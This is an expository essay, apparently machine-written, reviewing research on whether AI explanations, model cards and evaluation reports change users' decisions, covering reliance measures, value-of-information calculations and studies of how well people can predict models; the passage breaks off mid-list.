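# Do AI explanations and evaluation reports change the decisions of the people who use them?

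## What is measured: outputs, users and decisions

Explainable AI is a branch of machine learning research that tries to show people why an AI model behaves as it does. Developers, outside researchers and regulators also publish scores, test results and descriptions of models. All of this work assumes that it will help readers make better decisions. For example, a doctor should accept a computer's diagnosis when it is sound and reject it when it is not, an engineer should pick the right model for a job, and a company should release a system only if the tests support the release.

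Researchers have assumed an effect on users' decisions more often than they have measured one. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people often generate explanations and discard them without acting on them. Yet about three quarters of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed said that explanation methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Both could be true, since a person can find an explanation helpful without changing their decision.

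### Outputs and the choices they inform

An explanation is any output whose purpose is to tell a person why a model behaved as it did. Practitioners in that survey most often used feature attributions, which score how much each part of the input contributed to the model's output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, a well-known attribution method that approximates a complicated model near a single prediction with a simple, readable one. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) describes the usual example, in which a model predicts that a patient has flu, LIME lists the symptoms behind the prediction, and the doctor checks them against medical knowledge before accepting or rejecting the prediction. The LIME paper separately considers whether to trust a model at all, a decision an engineer faces when choosing between two candidates. In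 its experiments, non-experts who saw LIME's output could pick which of two models would do better in the real world.

A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a heat map over it. A radiologist might use one to check that a model's diagnosis depends on the lesion and not on an irrelevant part of the scan. However, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) points out that the radiologist needs to know whether the model relied on clinically relevant features, and a map of active pixels does not show this.

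A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have to differ for the output to change. For example, a bank's model would have approved a loan if the applicant's income had been higher. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed these explanations for people subject to automated decisions, who may want to understand the decision, contest it or get a different one next time. A self-explanation is a language model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer. Its typical reader is someone deciding whether to act on a chatbot's advice.

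Interpretability tools, which show information about a model's internal workings, have a much smaller audience. Their users are usually developers or auditors who must decide whether to repair the model, retrain it or withhold it from release.

The remaining outputs describe a model's general performance and rarely explain a particular answer. A benchmark score is a model's result on a fixed set of test tasks, and engineers use these scores to choose between models. An evaluation report gives the results of tests of a model's abilities, behaviour or risks. Its most important reader is the company or regulator that decides whether the model is released.

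*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page document called a model card. Researchers had found systematic errors in commercial face recognition and other products only after people were already using them. The card would state the model's intended uses, the uses to avoid, the training and test data, and the model's performance for separate groups, such as older women or people with darker skin. Mitchell and colleagues were unusually specific in predicting who would use the card and for what. Organisations would decide whether to adopt a model, software developers would design products around its weaknesses, and people affected by a model could use the card to pursue remedies. The paper included two sample cards, for a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments, but did not test these predictions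 in an experiment with readers.

AI developers now publish a longer version, the system card, when they release a model. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), most system cards are PDFs or web pages that readers cannot easily compare, and most cover the underlying model but not the security controls and other components around it. A company that wants to buy a finished product may therefore learn little about it from a system card.

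### The steps between publication and effect

Governments have required companies to disclose facts about their products for over a century, and researchers studying those laws faced the same measurement problem. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) argue in *The Political Economy of Transparency* that a disclosure works only if users perceive the information, consider it and act on it, and the disclosing organisation then responds to what users do. In *Preface to the Special Issue*, Mayhorn and Wogalter describe a similar model from research on warning labels. In their model, a warning passes from attention through comprehension, beliefs and motivation to behaviour, and a block at any stage can stop it.

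For AI explanations and reports the chain has roughly six steps, and a different measure captures each.

| Step | Usual measure | What the measure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The output is available | Counts of published documents | Whether anyone opens it |
| The user opens it | Access logs, downloads | Whether the user takes it in |
| The user understands it | Comprehension questions | Whether the user believes it |
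| The user believes it | Ratings of trust or confidence | Whether the user acts on it |
| The choice changes | Switched decisions | Whether the new choice is better |
| The result improves | Accuracy, cost, harm | Which earlier step made the difference |

Model documentation is often missing or incomplete. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 55,280 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and found no model card for 60% of them. In a sample of 378 model cards, only 6.9% had a section on metrics, which an engineer would need to compare models.

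Understanding tends to break down when the people who produce an output hand it to the people who make decisions. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, describe engineers who hand over a ranked list of influential variables and think that is enough explanation. A road-safety manager who gets that list wants to know what would happen to the prediction after a feasible intervention. The ranking doesn't show this, and a manager who reads it as a list of causes may well act on the wrong variable.

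Belief is the easiest step to measure because researchers only have to ask users, but the answers are a poor guide to the steps below it. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will satisfy users more than no explanation. If so, researchers can learn little about an explanation's content from a high satisfaction rating. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and concluded that trust ratings do not measure whether people follow the advice when they should.

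What counts as a choice also matters. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imagined AI systems for drug doses and course placement. They distinguish the system's output, the user's decision and the outcome. In their example, the system recommends 30 mg of penicillin, the doctor prescribes 50 mg, and the outcome is the patient's reduced pain. The interviews yielded 60 actions that people might take with the information, such as telephoning a pharmacist or opening the patient's record. An experiment that records only the final prescription would miss the telephone call. When asked what action an explanation would support, one doctor replied, "I think I would trust the application more." Mansi and colleagues count this change in mental state as an action, but that definition is too broad for a study of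 whether decisions change.

The last two steps are easy to confuse. Fung and colleagues say a disclosure has effects when it changes choices in observable ways, and is effective only when those changes serve the policy's aim. Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades did both. Customers moved to restaurants with better grades, hygiene improved, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. Nutrition labels sometimes had effects without being effective, as when dieters used them to pick foods low in fat but high in calories.

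### Changed decisions and better ones

A person may follow or reject an AI system's advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice, as when a doctor dismisses an accurate diagnosis from the system.

Suppose a doctor gives a yes-or-no verdict on each of 100 scans, using only the advice of a system that is right about 80 of them. The doctor then judges a comparable set using both the system's advice and an explanation.

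| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right (80 scans) | 70 without explanation, 76 with | Underreliance: 10 without, 4 with |
| Advice is wrong (20 scans) | Overreliance: 10 without, 18 with | 10 without, 2 with |

The explanation has led the doctor to follow the system on 94 scans instead of 80, and the doctor would probably report more trust in the system. Underreliance has fallen by more than half. But the number of correct verdicts has dropped from 80 to 78, because the explanation was persuasive whether the advice was right or wrong. A study that measured only agreement with the system would have counted the explanation as a success.

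The simple grid has a weakness of its own: it cannot tell a doctor whom the system persuaded from one who had already reached the same verdict. For this reason 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review had people decide first, then see the advice, then decide again. Researchers can then confine themselves to the cases where the advice could have made a difference. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the two measures that result:

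- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person began wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person began right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

A perfect user scores 100% on both measures, while someone who accepts all the AI's advice scores 100% on the first and zero on the second. The method is somewhat unrealistic, since a busy doctor may never form a separate opinion before looking at the screen, and having to commit to one may change how a person treats the advice.

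Overreliance rates are hard to compare across studies because researchers have not agreed on the denominator. If the person and the system are both wrong at the start and the person stays wrong, the older convention counts this as overreliance, while the newer pair of measures excludes it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports on teams that played a question-answering game with two AI systems as advisers. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help, and the advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. These percentages are shares of different totals, so they do not directly show that underreliance hurt the teams more than overreliance did. The change within one measure is more informative. Overreliance rose above 10% when both systems agreed on the same wrong answer.

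### What to compare with

Suppose the same doctor gets 72 scans out of 100 right with no AI system, 80 with the AI's advice alone, and 78 with the advice and an explanation. A researcher who compares only the first and last conditions will find an improvement of six scans and may well credit the explanation, even though adding it to the advice lowered the doctor's score by two.

An experiment on explanations needs three groups: people without AI, people with the advice alone, and people with the advice and the explanation. The difference between the first two groups measures the value of the advice, and the difference between the last two measures what the explanation adds. Many studies of AI assistance have lacked some of these comparisons. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some studies only test whether the person and system together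 do better than the person alone. That is a sensible test of the whole system, but it can't isolate the effect of the explanation.

Knowing the system's own accuracy also helps. In the example it is 80%, so the doctor who sees only the advice does no better than a rule of always following the system, and the doctor who also sees the explanation does worse. Before running an experiment, researchers can use decision theory to calculate the value of information, which here is how much any explanation could help an ideal user.

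Interpretability tools need the same kind of test, but against a different baseline. Orgad and colleagues define an action as a decision that people "would not have taken otherwise", meaning without the tool's findings. They complain that researchers mostly compare these tools with one another, when a developer who wants to change a model's behaviour could reword its instructions or train it further. On AxBench, a benchmark they cite, these two methods often beat interpretability methods at steering language models. The effect of evaluation reports on release decisions is even harder to measure, because a company decides once about each model, and nobody observes what it would have done without the report.

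### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) classifies tests of explanations by how closely each test resembles real use. Researchers in the field still use its scheme as their common vocabulary.

Application-grounded evaluation has real users do a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and tests whether the explanation helps them, for instance to catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted these tests to use a demanding baseline, namely how much an explanation written by another person would have helped.

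Human-grounded evaluation uses human participants but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. Participants may choose the better of two explanations or say how an input would have to change to produce a different output. They may also try to predict the model's output, which tests simulatability, or how well a person can anticipate what the model will do.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher chooses a formal property as a proxy for quality and computes it. Examples are sparsity, meaning that the explanation mentions few features, and faithfulness, the degree to which the explanation matches what the model computes. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered this approach most appropriate when tests with people had already validated that kind of model. They also accepted it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. They did not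 settle which computed properties predict success on which real tasks.

Most of the field has worked at this third level without the earlier validation. Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and 11% included a study with users. The percentages are approximate because a language model classified the papers, and it agreed with human readers on 88% of a sample of 25 answers. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found human studies in only 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. Their search could find a human study only if the title or abstract used certain phrases, such as "user evaluation", so it must have missed many. They concede that their figure could be off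 by a factor of ten, which would give 7%. An earlier survey of 300 papers, which they cite, found that one in five tested a method with users. Studies with users are more common at conferences on human-computer interaction, but they are a minority in every count.

Experiments with users are rare partly because they are harder to run than automatic tests. A computer can score the faithfulness of explanations on thousands of examples without anyone's consent, whereas an experiment with doctors requires recruitment, payment and ethical approval. Its result may also apply only to one hospital task, which is why such experiments are rare in research on language models, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) found. Orgad and colleagues observe that conferences accept papers on the novelty of a method alone, without requiring a demonstration that anyone can use it, which also gives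 researchers less reason to run these experiments.

Even experiments that involve people rarely reach the first level. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, often crowd workers hired online for small tasks. In 45% of the studies, the tasks were unrelated to the participants' expertise.

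## How much an explanation or report could be worth in theory

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, can be used to calculate, without an experiment, the most a piece of information could be worth to the person who receives it. The calculation requires the person's possible choices, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and the payoff of each choice in each state. The information, such as a test result, a model's prediction or a heat map, is called a signal.

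The value of information is the expected payoff of the best choice with the signal, minus the expected payoff of the best choice without it. For a signal S with possible results s, a choice a, an unknown state θ and a payoff u:

Value of S = Σₛ P(s) · maxₐ E[u(a, θ) | s] − maxₐ E[u(a, θ)]

The first term is the average payoff from making the best choice for each possible result, weighted by how often each result occurs. artint.info's *The Value of Information and Control*, a section of an online AI textbook, gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. The best policy has an expected payoff of 77 with only a weather forecast and 91 with certain knowledge of the weather. That knowledge is therefore worth 14, and no improved forecast could be worth more.

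An explanation or report never has negative value for an ideal decision-maker, who can ignore it if it is useless. It has zero value if the best choice is the same whatever its contents. A report can therefore be accurate, expensive and surprising but still worth nothing for a given decision.

### A release decision in numbers

Suppose a company must either release a new model or hold it back. The company loses 100 if it releases a dangerous model, 5 if it holds back a safe one, and nothing otherwise. Its evaluation catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous.

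Without the evaluation, releasing the model has an expected loss of 10 and holding it back has an expected loss of 4.5, so the company should hold it back. With the evaluation, the company can hold back a flagged model and release an unflagged one. It loses 100 in the 2% of cases where the evaluation misses a dangerous model, and 5 in the 9% of cases where it flags a safe one. The expected loss falls to 2 + 0.45 = 2.45, so the evaluation is worth 4.5 − 2.45 = 2.05. If the company reads the report only half the time and otherwise holds the model back, the value halves to about 1.03.

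This company would have held the model back without the evaluation, so a flag doesn't change its decision. All the value comes from clean results, which lower the chance of danger to 2.4% and make release the better choice. The evaluation therefore helps by allowing good releases, though we tend to think of safety evaluations as a way to stop bad ones.

Now suppose the company initially puts the chance of danger at 0.5%. A flag raises this nearly eightfold, to 3.9%. But holding the model back is the better choice only when the chance of danger exceeds 4.8%, so the company should release the model whether or not the evaluation flags it.

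| Chance of danger before testing | Best choice without the evaluation | Best choice after a flag | Best choice after a clean result | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Release (cost 0.50) | Release | Release | 0 |
| 2% | Release (cost 2.00) | Hold back | Release | 1.11 |
| 10% | Hold back (cost 4.50) | Hold back | Release | 2.05 |
| 20% | Hold back (cost 4.00) | Hold back | Hold back | 0 |

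This evaluation has value only if the company's initial estimate of the chance of danger is between about 0.6% and 18%. That range depends on the costs. If holding back a safe model cost 1 instead of 5, the evaluation would be worth 0.30 to the company that starts at 0.5%. Two companies could therefore agree on every number in the same report and reasonably make different decisions.

A report can also leave a company worse off if the company doesn't respond to it ideally. If the company initially estimates the danger at 0.5% and blocks release after every flag, its expected cost rises from 0.50 to 0.60. There may still be good reasons for that rule, for example if outsiders don't trust the company's own estimate.

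Nobody knows the real costs and probabilities this precisely, but the exercise shows what an evaluator has to settle in advance. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that designers of safety evaluations first identify the decision the results will inform, and then work out the threats, the capabilities a model would need to carry them out, and the threshold at which a capability counts as dangerous. In its running example, the decision is whether to allow deployment of a system that might help software developers with no security expertise attack critical infrastructure. Without a threshold, nobody can tell which results would change that decision.

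### Three values of an explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply the same calculation to explanations. In their main example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy after seeing a chest X-ray, a model's risk score and an explanation of the score. A biopsy earns 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not, and skipping the biopsy earns 0.5 either way. They define three quantities, which a researcher would estimate in this order:

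- The theoretical value is how much better an ideal reasoner does with the full input than with only the base rate, meaning how common the disease is.
- The human-complementary value is the part of the available information that people's unaided decisions do not already contain. To estimate it, the researcher gives the ideal reasoner those decisions in place of the input and measures how far its score falls short.
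- The behavioural value is the difference in average payoff between people who get the explanation and people who don't, usually in a randomised experiment.

The theoretical value of an explanation is the most that better use of the input could achieve. It depends only on the task, so it is the same for every explanation used in that task. Using hospital records, Guo and colleagues estimated it at about 0.12 for the biopsy decision, roughly a quarter of the score that the ideal reasoner gets from the base rate alone.

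They then asked how much of this gain an ideal reasoner could get from the explanation without seeing the X-ray. They compared LIME and another attribution method, SHAP, with two kinds of similar past case, one where the model had made the same prediction and one where it had made the opposite one. The past cases carried more information than the attributions, but all four fell far short of the full gain. None added much to the doctors' decisions, which the researchers had inferred from radiology reports. These explanations could therefore help mainly by getting the doctor to read the X-ray better.

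The ceiling is a somewhat fragile estimate. No two X-rays are identical, so a program that memorised the outcome for each image would appear to predict perfectly. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar images and checking the result on data they had set aside. Grouping loses detail, so people who see the original images could in principle do better than the calculated ceiling.

### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

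Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal reasoner who has the input and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation. A fixed procedure computes the explanation from the input and the prediction. An ideal reasoner knows how all three relate to the outcome and can carry out any calculation, so the explanation adds no new information. The proof rests on a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing a signal can't make it more useful for any decision. By the same argument, the model's prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has everything the model used.

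That last condition often doesn't hold in practice. If the model used laboratory results that the doctor hasn't seen, an explanation that lists them gives the doctor new facts. When the doctor has the full input, an explanation can help only if the doctor falls short of the ideal.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an enemy. Under classical information theory, which puts no limit on computing power, these messages reveal as much about the enemy's plans as the plain text would, but a person can't use them until someone decrypts them. The paper therefore defines usable information as the improvement in prediction available to an observer who is restricted to a particular set of methods. On this definition, computation can create usable information. An explanation could help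 a doctor in the same way, by doing analysis of the input that the doctor doesn't have the time or ability to do.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea further by dividing data into the patterns a limited observer can learn and the part that looks random to that observer. By design, its measure doesn't depend on what the observer will use the patterns for. This makes it suitable for choosing training data, but it can't show whether an explanation would change a decision, since that depends on the payoffs.

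How an explanation helps depends on how the user is limited. Guo and colleagues describe one kind of user who sees the input only through noise and may find a short list of important features easier to interpret. Another has accurate beliefs but chooses erratically, and may use the explanation to judge when to defer to the model. A user who doesn't know how the features or the predictions relate to the outcome can't benefit in either way, and to help them the explanation would have to give the probability that the advice is right. A layperson looking at a heat map over an X-ray may well be in this position.

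### Overlap between the user and the AI

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) show how an informative signal can leave a person worse off. They study AI advice without explanations, but the reasoning applies to any signal. For squared error and some other standard ways of scoring decisions, they prove that the benefit of the advice equals its value to an ideal user who knows what the person knows, minus a penalty for the person's misuse of it. If the penalty is larger than that value, the person does better without the advice.

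They examine double counting, in which a doctor reads an X-ray, gets a verdict from an AI system that has read the same X-ray, and treats agreement as independent confirmation. When the doctor and the system share little information, the advice helps despite this error. When their information overlaps moderately, a weak system does harm and only a sufficiently strong one helps. When the overlap is high, either the doctor alone or the AI alone does better than the doctor with AI advice.

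The overlap also affects how much a buyer can learn from a benchmark score. Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy patients. An alarm from either one, taken alone, means only a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both raise an alarm and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%. So a system that is nearly useless alone can be valuable to this doctor. A very accurate system may add almost nothing if it relies on the same evidence as the doctor. A buyer can't distinguish these cases from a benchmark score, because it measures the system alone.

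Some experimental evidence supports measuring what information people lack. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports an online experiment in which people improved more over their unaided performance when the AI model had more information that their own decisions did not reflect. The experiment compared models, so it doesn't show that the measure would predict which explanations work.

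### Two studies re-analysed and a simulated audit

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to data from earlier experiments, including one in which Lai and Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones. Without help, people's judgements captured only about a fifth of the available value. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points when people saw a heat map of influential words and by 8 points when they saw two similar reviews.

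Accuracy also rose by 7 points with a heat map that highlighted words at random. The margins of error for the real and random heat maps overlap, so the benefit may have been largely unrelated to which words were highlighted. Perhaps any highlighting made participants read more carefully. In the other study, people judged whether reviews were positive or negative. The explanations contained almost no information beyond what was already in people's judgements, and accuracy changed by at most two points.

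Guo and colleagues say that the framework would have predicted this second result. That is plausible, but they already knew the results of both experiments, and two experiments are not many. A better test would be to publish the calculated values before running the experiment.

They also applied the framework to a sparse autoencoder, an interpretability tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features that ideally each respond to one recognisable pattern. They trained two small language models, one on toxic comments and one on non-toxic comments. The user saw a prompt and one model's continuation, and had to decide which comments the model had been trained on. The user could also see written descriptions of one to five of the most important features.

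An ideal reasoner could get about 96% of the available value from three features. The actual user, the language model Qwen3-14B, gained nothing from one or two features, 2 percentage points of accuracy from three, and 4 points from five. These figures suggest that the tool produced useful findings and the model mostly failed to use them. A language model also wrote the feature descriptions. The experiment shows how to do the calculation but provides no evidence about human auditors.

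### Explanations that make advice easier to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person check whether the AI's advice is correct. This gives designers a criterion for a good explanation, which theoretical ceilings don't provide. The paper defines success as complementary performance, which means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

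Their clearest example is a maze, where a person must decide whether an AI system is right that there is a route to the exit. Without an explanation, the person has to trust the system or solve the maze. If the system draws the route, the person can trace it in seconds, accept the answer if the route works, and spend time only on the mazes where it doesn't. Computer science has a large class of problems like this, where finding a solution may take a very long time but checking one is quick.

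Even an adviser that is usually wrong can be useful if people can check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine a system that is right only 10% of the time but always lets the user see whether it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82% with its help, and someone who is 50% accurate would reach 55%.

Feature attributions rarely allow this kind of check. A reader can confirm that Einstein was born in Ulm if the system highlights a sentence stating this in a source the reader trusts. But if the system highlights the enthusiastic phrases in a film review and concludes that the review is positive, the reader still doesn't know what the rest of the review contains. Even an explanation that faithfully describes how the model reached its answer may not help the reader judge whether the answer is correct, because believable reasoning can lead to a wrong answer and bad reasoning to a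 right one.

To support the argument, Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from published experiments. In five, they judged that the explanation let people check the AI's advice, and all five showed complementary performance. Three of the other 24 also showed it, but people in those three did as well when they saw only the advice and the system's confidence. The pattern is striking but weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public. The five successes also involved questions with definite answers, such as mazes and trivia, so something else about those tasks might explain the success.

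Guo and colleagues object that an explanation can help without letting anyone check the answer. People might learn from it that the model is unreliable on this kind of case, and so rely on their own knowledge. The hotel-review experiment, in which heat maps raised accuracy, seems to support them, but Fok and Weld list it as a failure. Both descriptions can be correct, because Guo and colleagues compare people with and without the explanation, while Fok and Weld also require the person and the AI together to beat the AI alone. A hospital that has already decided to keep doctors in charge would care about the first comparison, but one considering full automation would need the second.

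Fok and Weld concede that an explanation sometimes exposes a glaring fault, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung, but they think such cases are rare. They also limit their claim to single decisions and leave out debugging and audits, where someone wants to know how a model will behave in general.

People may also read an explanation instead of checking the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking to record where participants looked while considering AI advice on shift plans. When the advice came with an explanation, they looked more at the explanation and less at the plan itself. Explanations barely changed how much advice they accepted and did not make them more confident. The verification argument assumes that people will use an easier check when they have one, and this result suggests that designers can't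 count on that.

### Judging interpretability by the actions it supports

Orgad and colleagues extend the demand for practical value to interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. They argue that researchers should judge this work partly by whether its findings lead to decisions outside the field, such as how to train a model, when to override it or whether it complies with a law. They rate work on concreteness, which is how precisely the researchers specify an action, and validation, which is how well they have shown that the action works. A claim that findings "could inform safety research" scores low on both scales, while a method that edits a particular fact in a model, with tests of the edited model, scores high.

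The standard of proof varies with the user. A developer's method should beat the ordinary alternatives and leave the model's other abilities intact. An explanation for a doctor should improve the doctor's work and shouldn't change much when someone reruns the method. A regulator's tool should make oversight cheaper than blunt measures such as pausing deployment. This last test is close to a value-of-information calculation, because it compares the regulator's options with and without the tool.

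Orgad and colleagues also give examples where they think the standard has been met. In robot learning, researchers estimated which training demonstrations were harming performance, and got leading results with 33% of the original data. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are a small share of the literature. At a 2025 workshop on this subject, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who complained that the work was not actionable enough. Technical barriers contribute too, since most of the methods require a model's weights, which the companies with the most powerful models often keep private.

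The researcher David Bau raises the main objection. He defends curiosity-driven work because nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful. Decision theory partly supports Bau. A finding that changes no current decision has no value for current decisions, but it may be very valuable for one that nobody has thought of yet. Orgad and colleagues give an example themselves. A 2021 analysis of how language models store associations included no recommended action, but later researchers built model-editing methods on it. Orgad and colleagues reply that they want the field to track practical use and do not want to forbid everything else. That seems reasonable for a field as a whole, but it is less helpful to a reviewer who has to judge a single exploratory paper.

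### What a calculation can rule out before a study

A researcher can often find out in an afternoon that an experiment isn't worth running. If no result in a report would change the choice, as with the company that starts at a 0.5% chance of danger, presenting the report better can't make it useful for that decision. If an ideal reasoner with the full input barely beats someone who makes the same choice every time, a heat map won't help much either. Guo and colleagues also suggest a pilot in which people decide without explanations. If their decisions already contain nearly all the information in a proposed explanation, the researcher should look for a different explanation or a different task.

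The ceiling also determines how large an experiment must be. Suppose doctors are right about 80% of scans with AI advice alone, and an ideal reasoner would be right about 82%. Detecting the whole two-point gain would take roughly 6,000 independent verdicts in each group, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. A ten-point gain would take about 200. An experiment with 200 verdicts per group would therefore be a poor test of an explanation that could add at most two points.

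An explanation's measured benefit can exceed its theoretical value when people without the explanation do worse than they would by following the base rate. Guo and colleagues consider this a sign of a badly designed task, because the researchers could have helped participants just by telling them the base rate.

The calculation is much less useful for choosing between explanations that pass these tests. Guo and colleagues warn that the explanation with the most information may not be the one that helps people most. The random heat map is an extreme case. The words it highlighted gave no information about whether a hotel review was genuine, but people's accuracy still went up.

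## Tests of whether explanations help people predict a model

Someone who understands how a model works should be able to predict what it will do. Researchers therefore often test an explanation by asking people to predict a model's outputs, with and without the explanation. The scoring is objective because each prediction can be checked against the model's actual output.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

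In forward simulation, a person sees a new input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, and then predicts the model's output for a changed version of the input.

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan for someone who earns $40,000 a year and owes $5,000, and the explanation gives low debt as the main reason. A forward question would describe a different applicant, while a counterfactual question might raise this applicant's debt to $15,000 or cut their income to $35,000. Anyone who believes the explanation will expect the extra debt to matter more than the lost income.

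Suppose people see an explanation and then get 16 of these 20 questions right. They might have got 14 right without it, using common sense about lending. To check, researchers run a baseline round in which people make predictions before they see any explanations. If they get 14 right in that round, the explanation has added two correct answers, or 10 percentage points.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, were the first to combine a baseline round with three other precautions. They tested people on examples that hadn't been explained, because some explanations give away the model's answer. LIME's output, for instance, can include the model's predicted probability. They required people to predict the model's answer in every case, so that an explanation method couldn't score well by covering only a few. They also balanced the test cases between those the model got right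 and wrong. Otherwise, someone who knew all the correct answers could predict a 90% accurate model 90% of the time without knowing anything about how it works.

### Early experiments with text, tables and images

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted what the model would output. They then studied the same examples with explanations and made the same predictions again. The explanations were LIME, simple rules that nearly always give the model's output, similar known cases, a series of edits that reverses the output, and a combination of all four.

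Across more than 2,100 predictions, only two improvements were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on the census data by 11 points, from an average baseline of 71%. Similar cases raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by about 10 points, from 63%. With 20 such comparisons, we would expect about one significant result by chance even if no method worked. The margins of error were around 10 points, so the study could easily have missed moderate benefits. Students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped. They rated the combination among the best, but it didn't clearly improve their predictions.

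A linear model should be much easier to predict, since it only adds up a weight for each word. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, asked crowd workers to predict whether such a model would classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. During practice, one group saw highlighting that showed the model's actual weights. On test reviews without highlighting, this group predicted 54.5% of outputs correctly and a control group predicted 53.1%, both hardly better than tossing a coin. Forgetting probably doesn't fully explain these poor results, because workers saw a test review after every two practice reviews.

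The same participants also edited reviews to make the model less confident, and the explanations did help with this task. On test reviews, people who had seen the weights reduced the model's confidence by 8.9 points on average, compared with 5.9 in the control group. Those shown the weights may have learned that certain words mattered without being able to work out how all the words in a review combined. For BERT, an early language model, two standard attribution methods did not help with either task. People did get better at lowering BERT's confidence when they saw influential words from a linear model trained to imitate it.

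Saliency maps have a better record, at least for some images. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online and showed each person one kind of map or none. Participants went through three rounds, each with five practice images and seven test images, and saw no maps during the tests.

| Task | Final accuracy without maps | Final accuracy with maps |
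|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves, which the model told apart by the background | 63% | 84% with Grad-CAM, a popular method |
| Leaves from two plant families | 79% | 86% with SmoothGrad |
| Two species of fox | 59% | No significant benefit from any of six methods |

Colin and colleagues suggest that maps show which parts of an image a model relies on, but not which features it uses within them. For the huskies, the location was enough, because a map that highlighted the snow revealed the model's mistake. But a map that highlights a fox's ears doesn't show which feature of the ears matters. In support of this, the maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

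The study also included a control group that saw maps of visually striking areas, unrelated to the model. These maps gave no clear benefit, so the improvement with real maps probably came from the content of the real maps. In the hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues re-analysed, by contrast, random highlighting helped almost as much as real highlighting. Standard faithfulness scores did not predict which maps would help people, and the relationship was if anything slightly negative. Many papers on new methods report only such scores, which are therefore weak evidence that the methods help people.

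*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether four kinds of visual explanation help people judge if a model's prediction is correct, rather than predict what the model will say. It had nearly 1,000 participants, who found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they saw four predictions for one image, each with its explanation, they picked the correct one only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They still preferred a model with explanations, and would switch to one without them only if it was at least 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate.

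*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, and for hiding numerical values that some of the models use when they compare an image with stored examples. This is a reasonable complaint about the results for those models, but it doesn't much affect the results for heat maps.

### Language models that explain themselves

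A language model can explain itself in general terms, and its explanation may then imply answers to many other questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, proposed two measures based on this:

- Simulation precision is the share of these other questions on which the model gives the answer that a reader would infer from the explanation.
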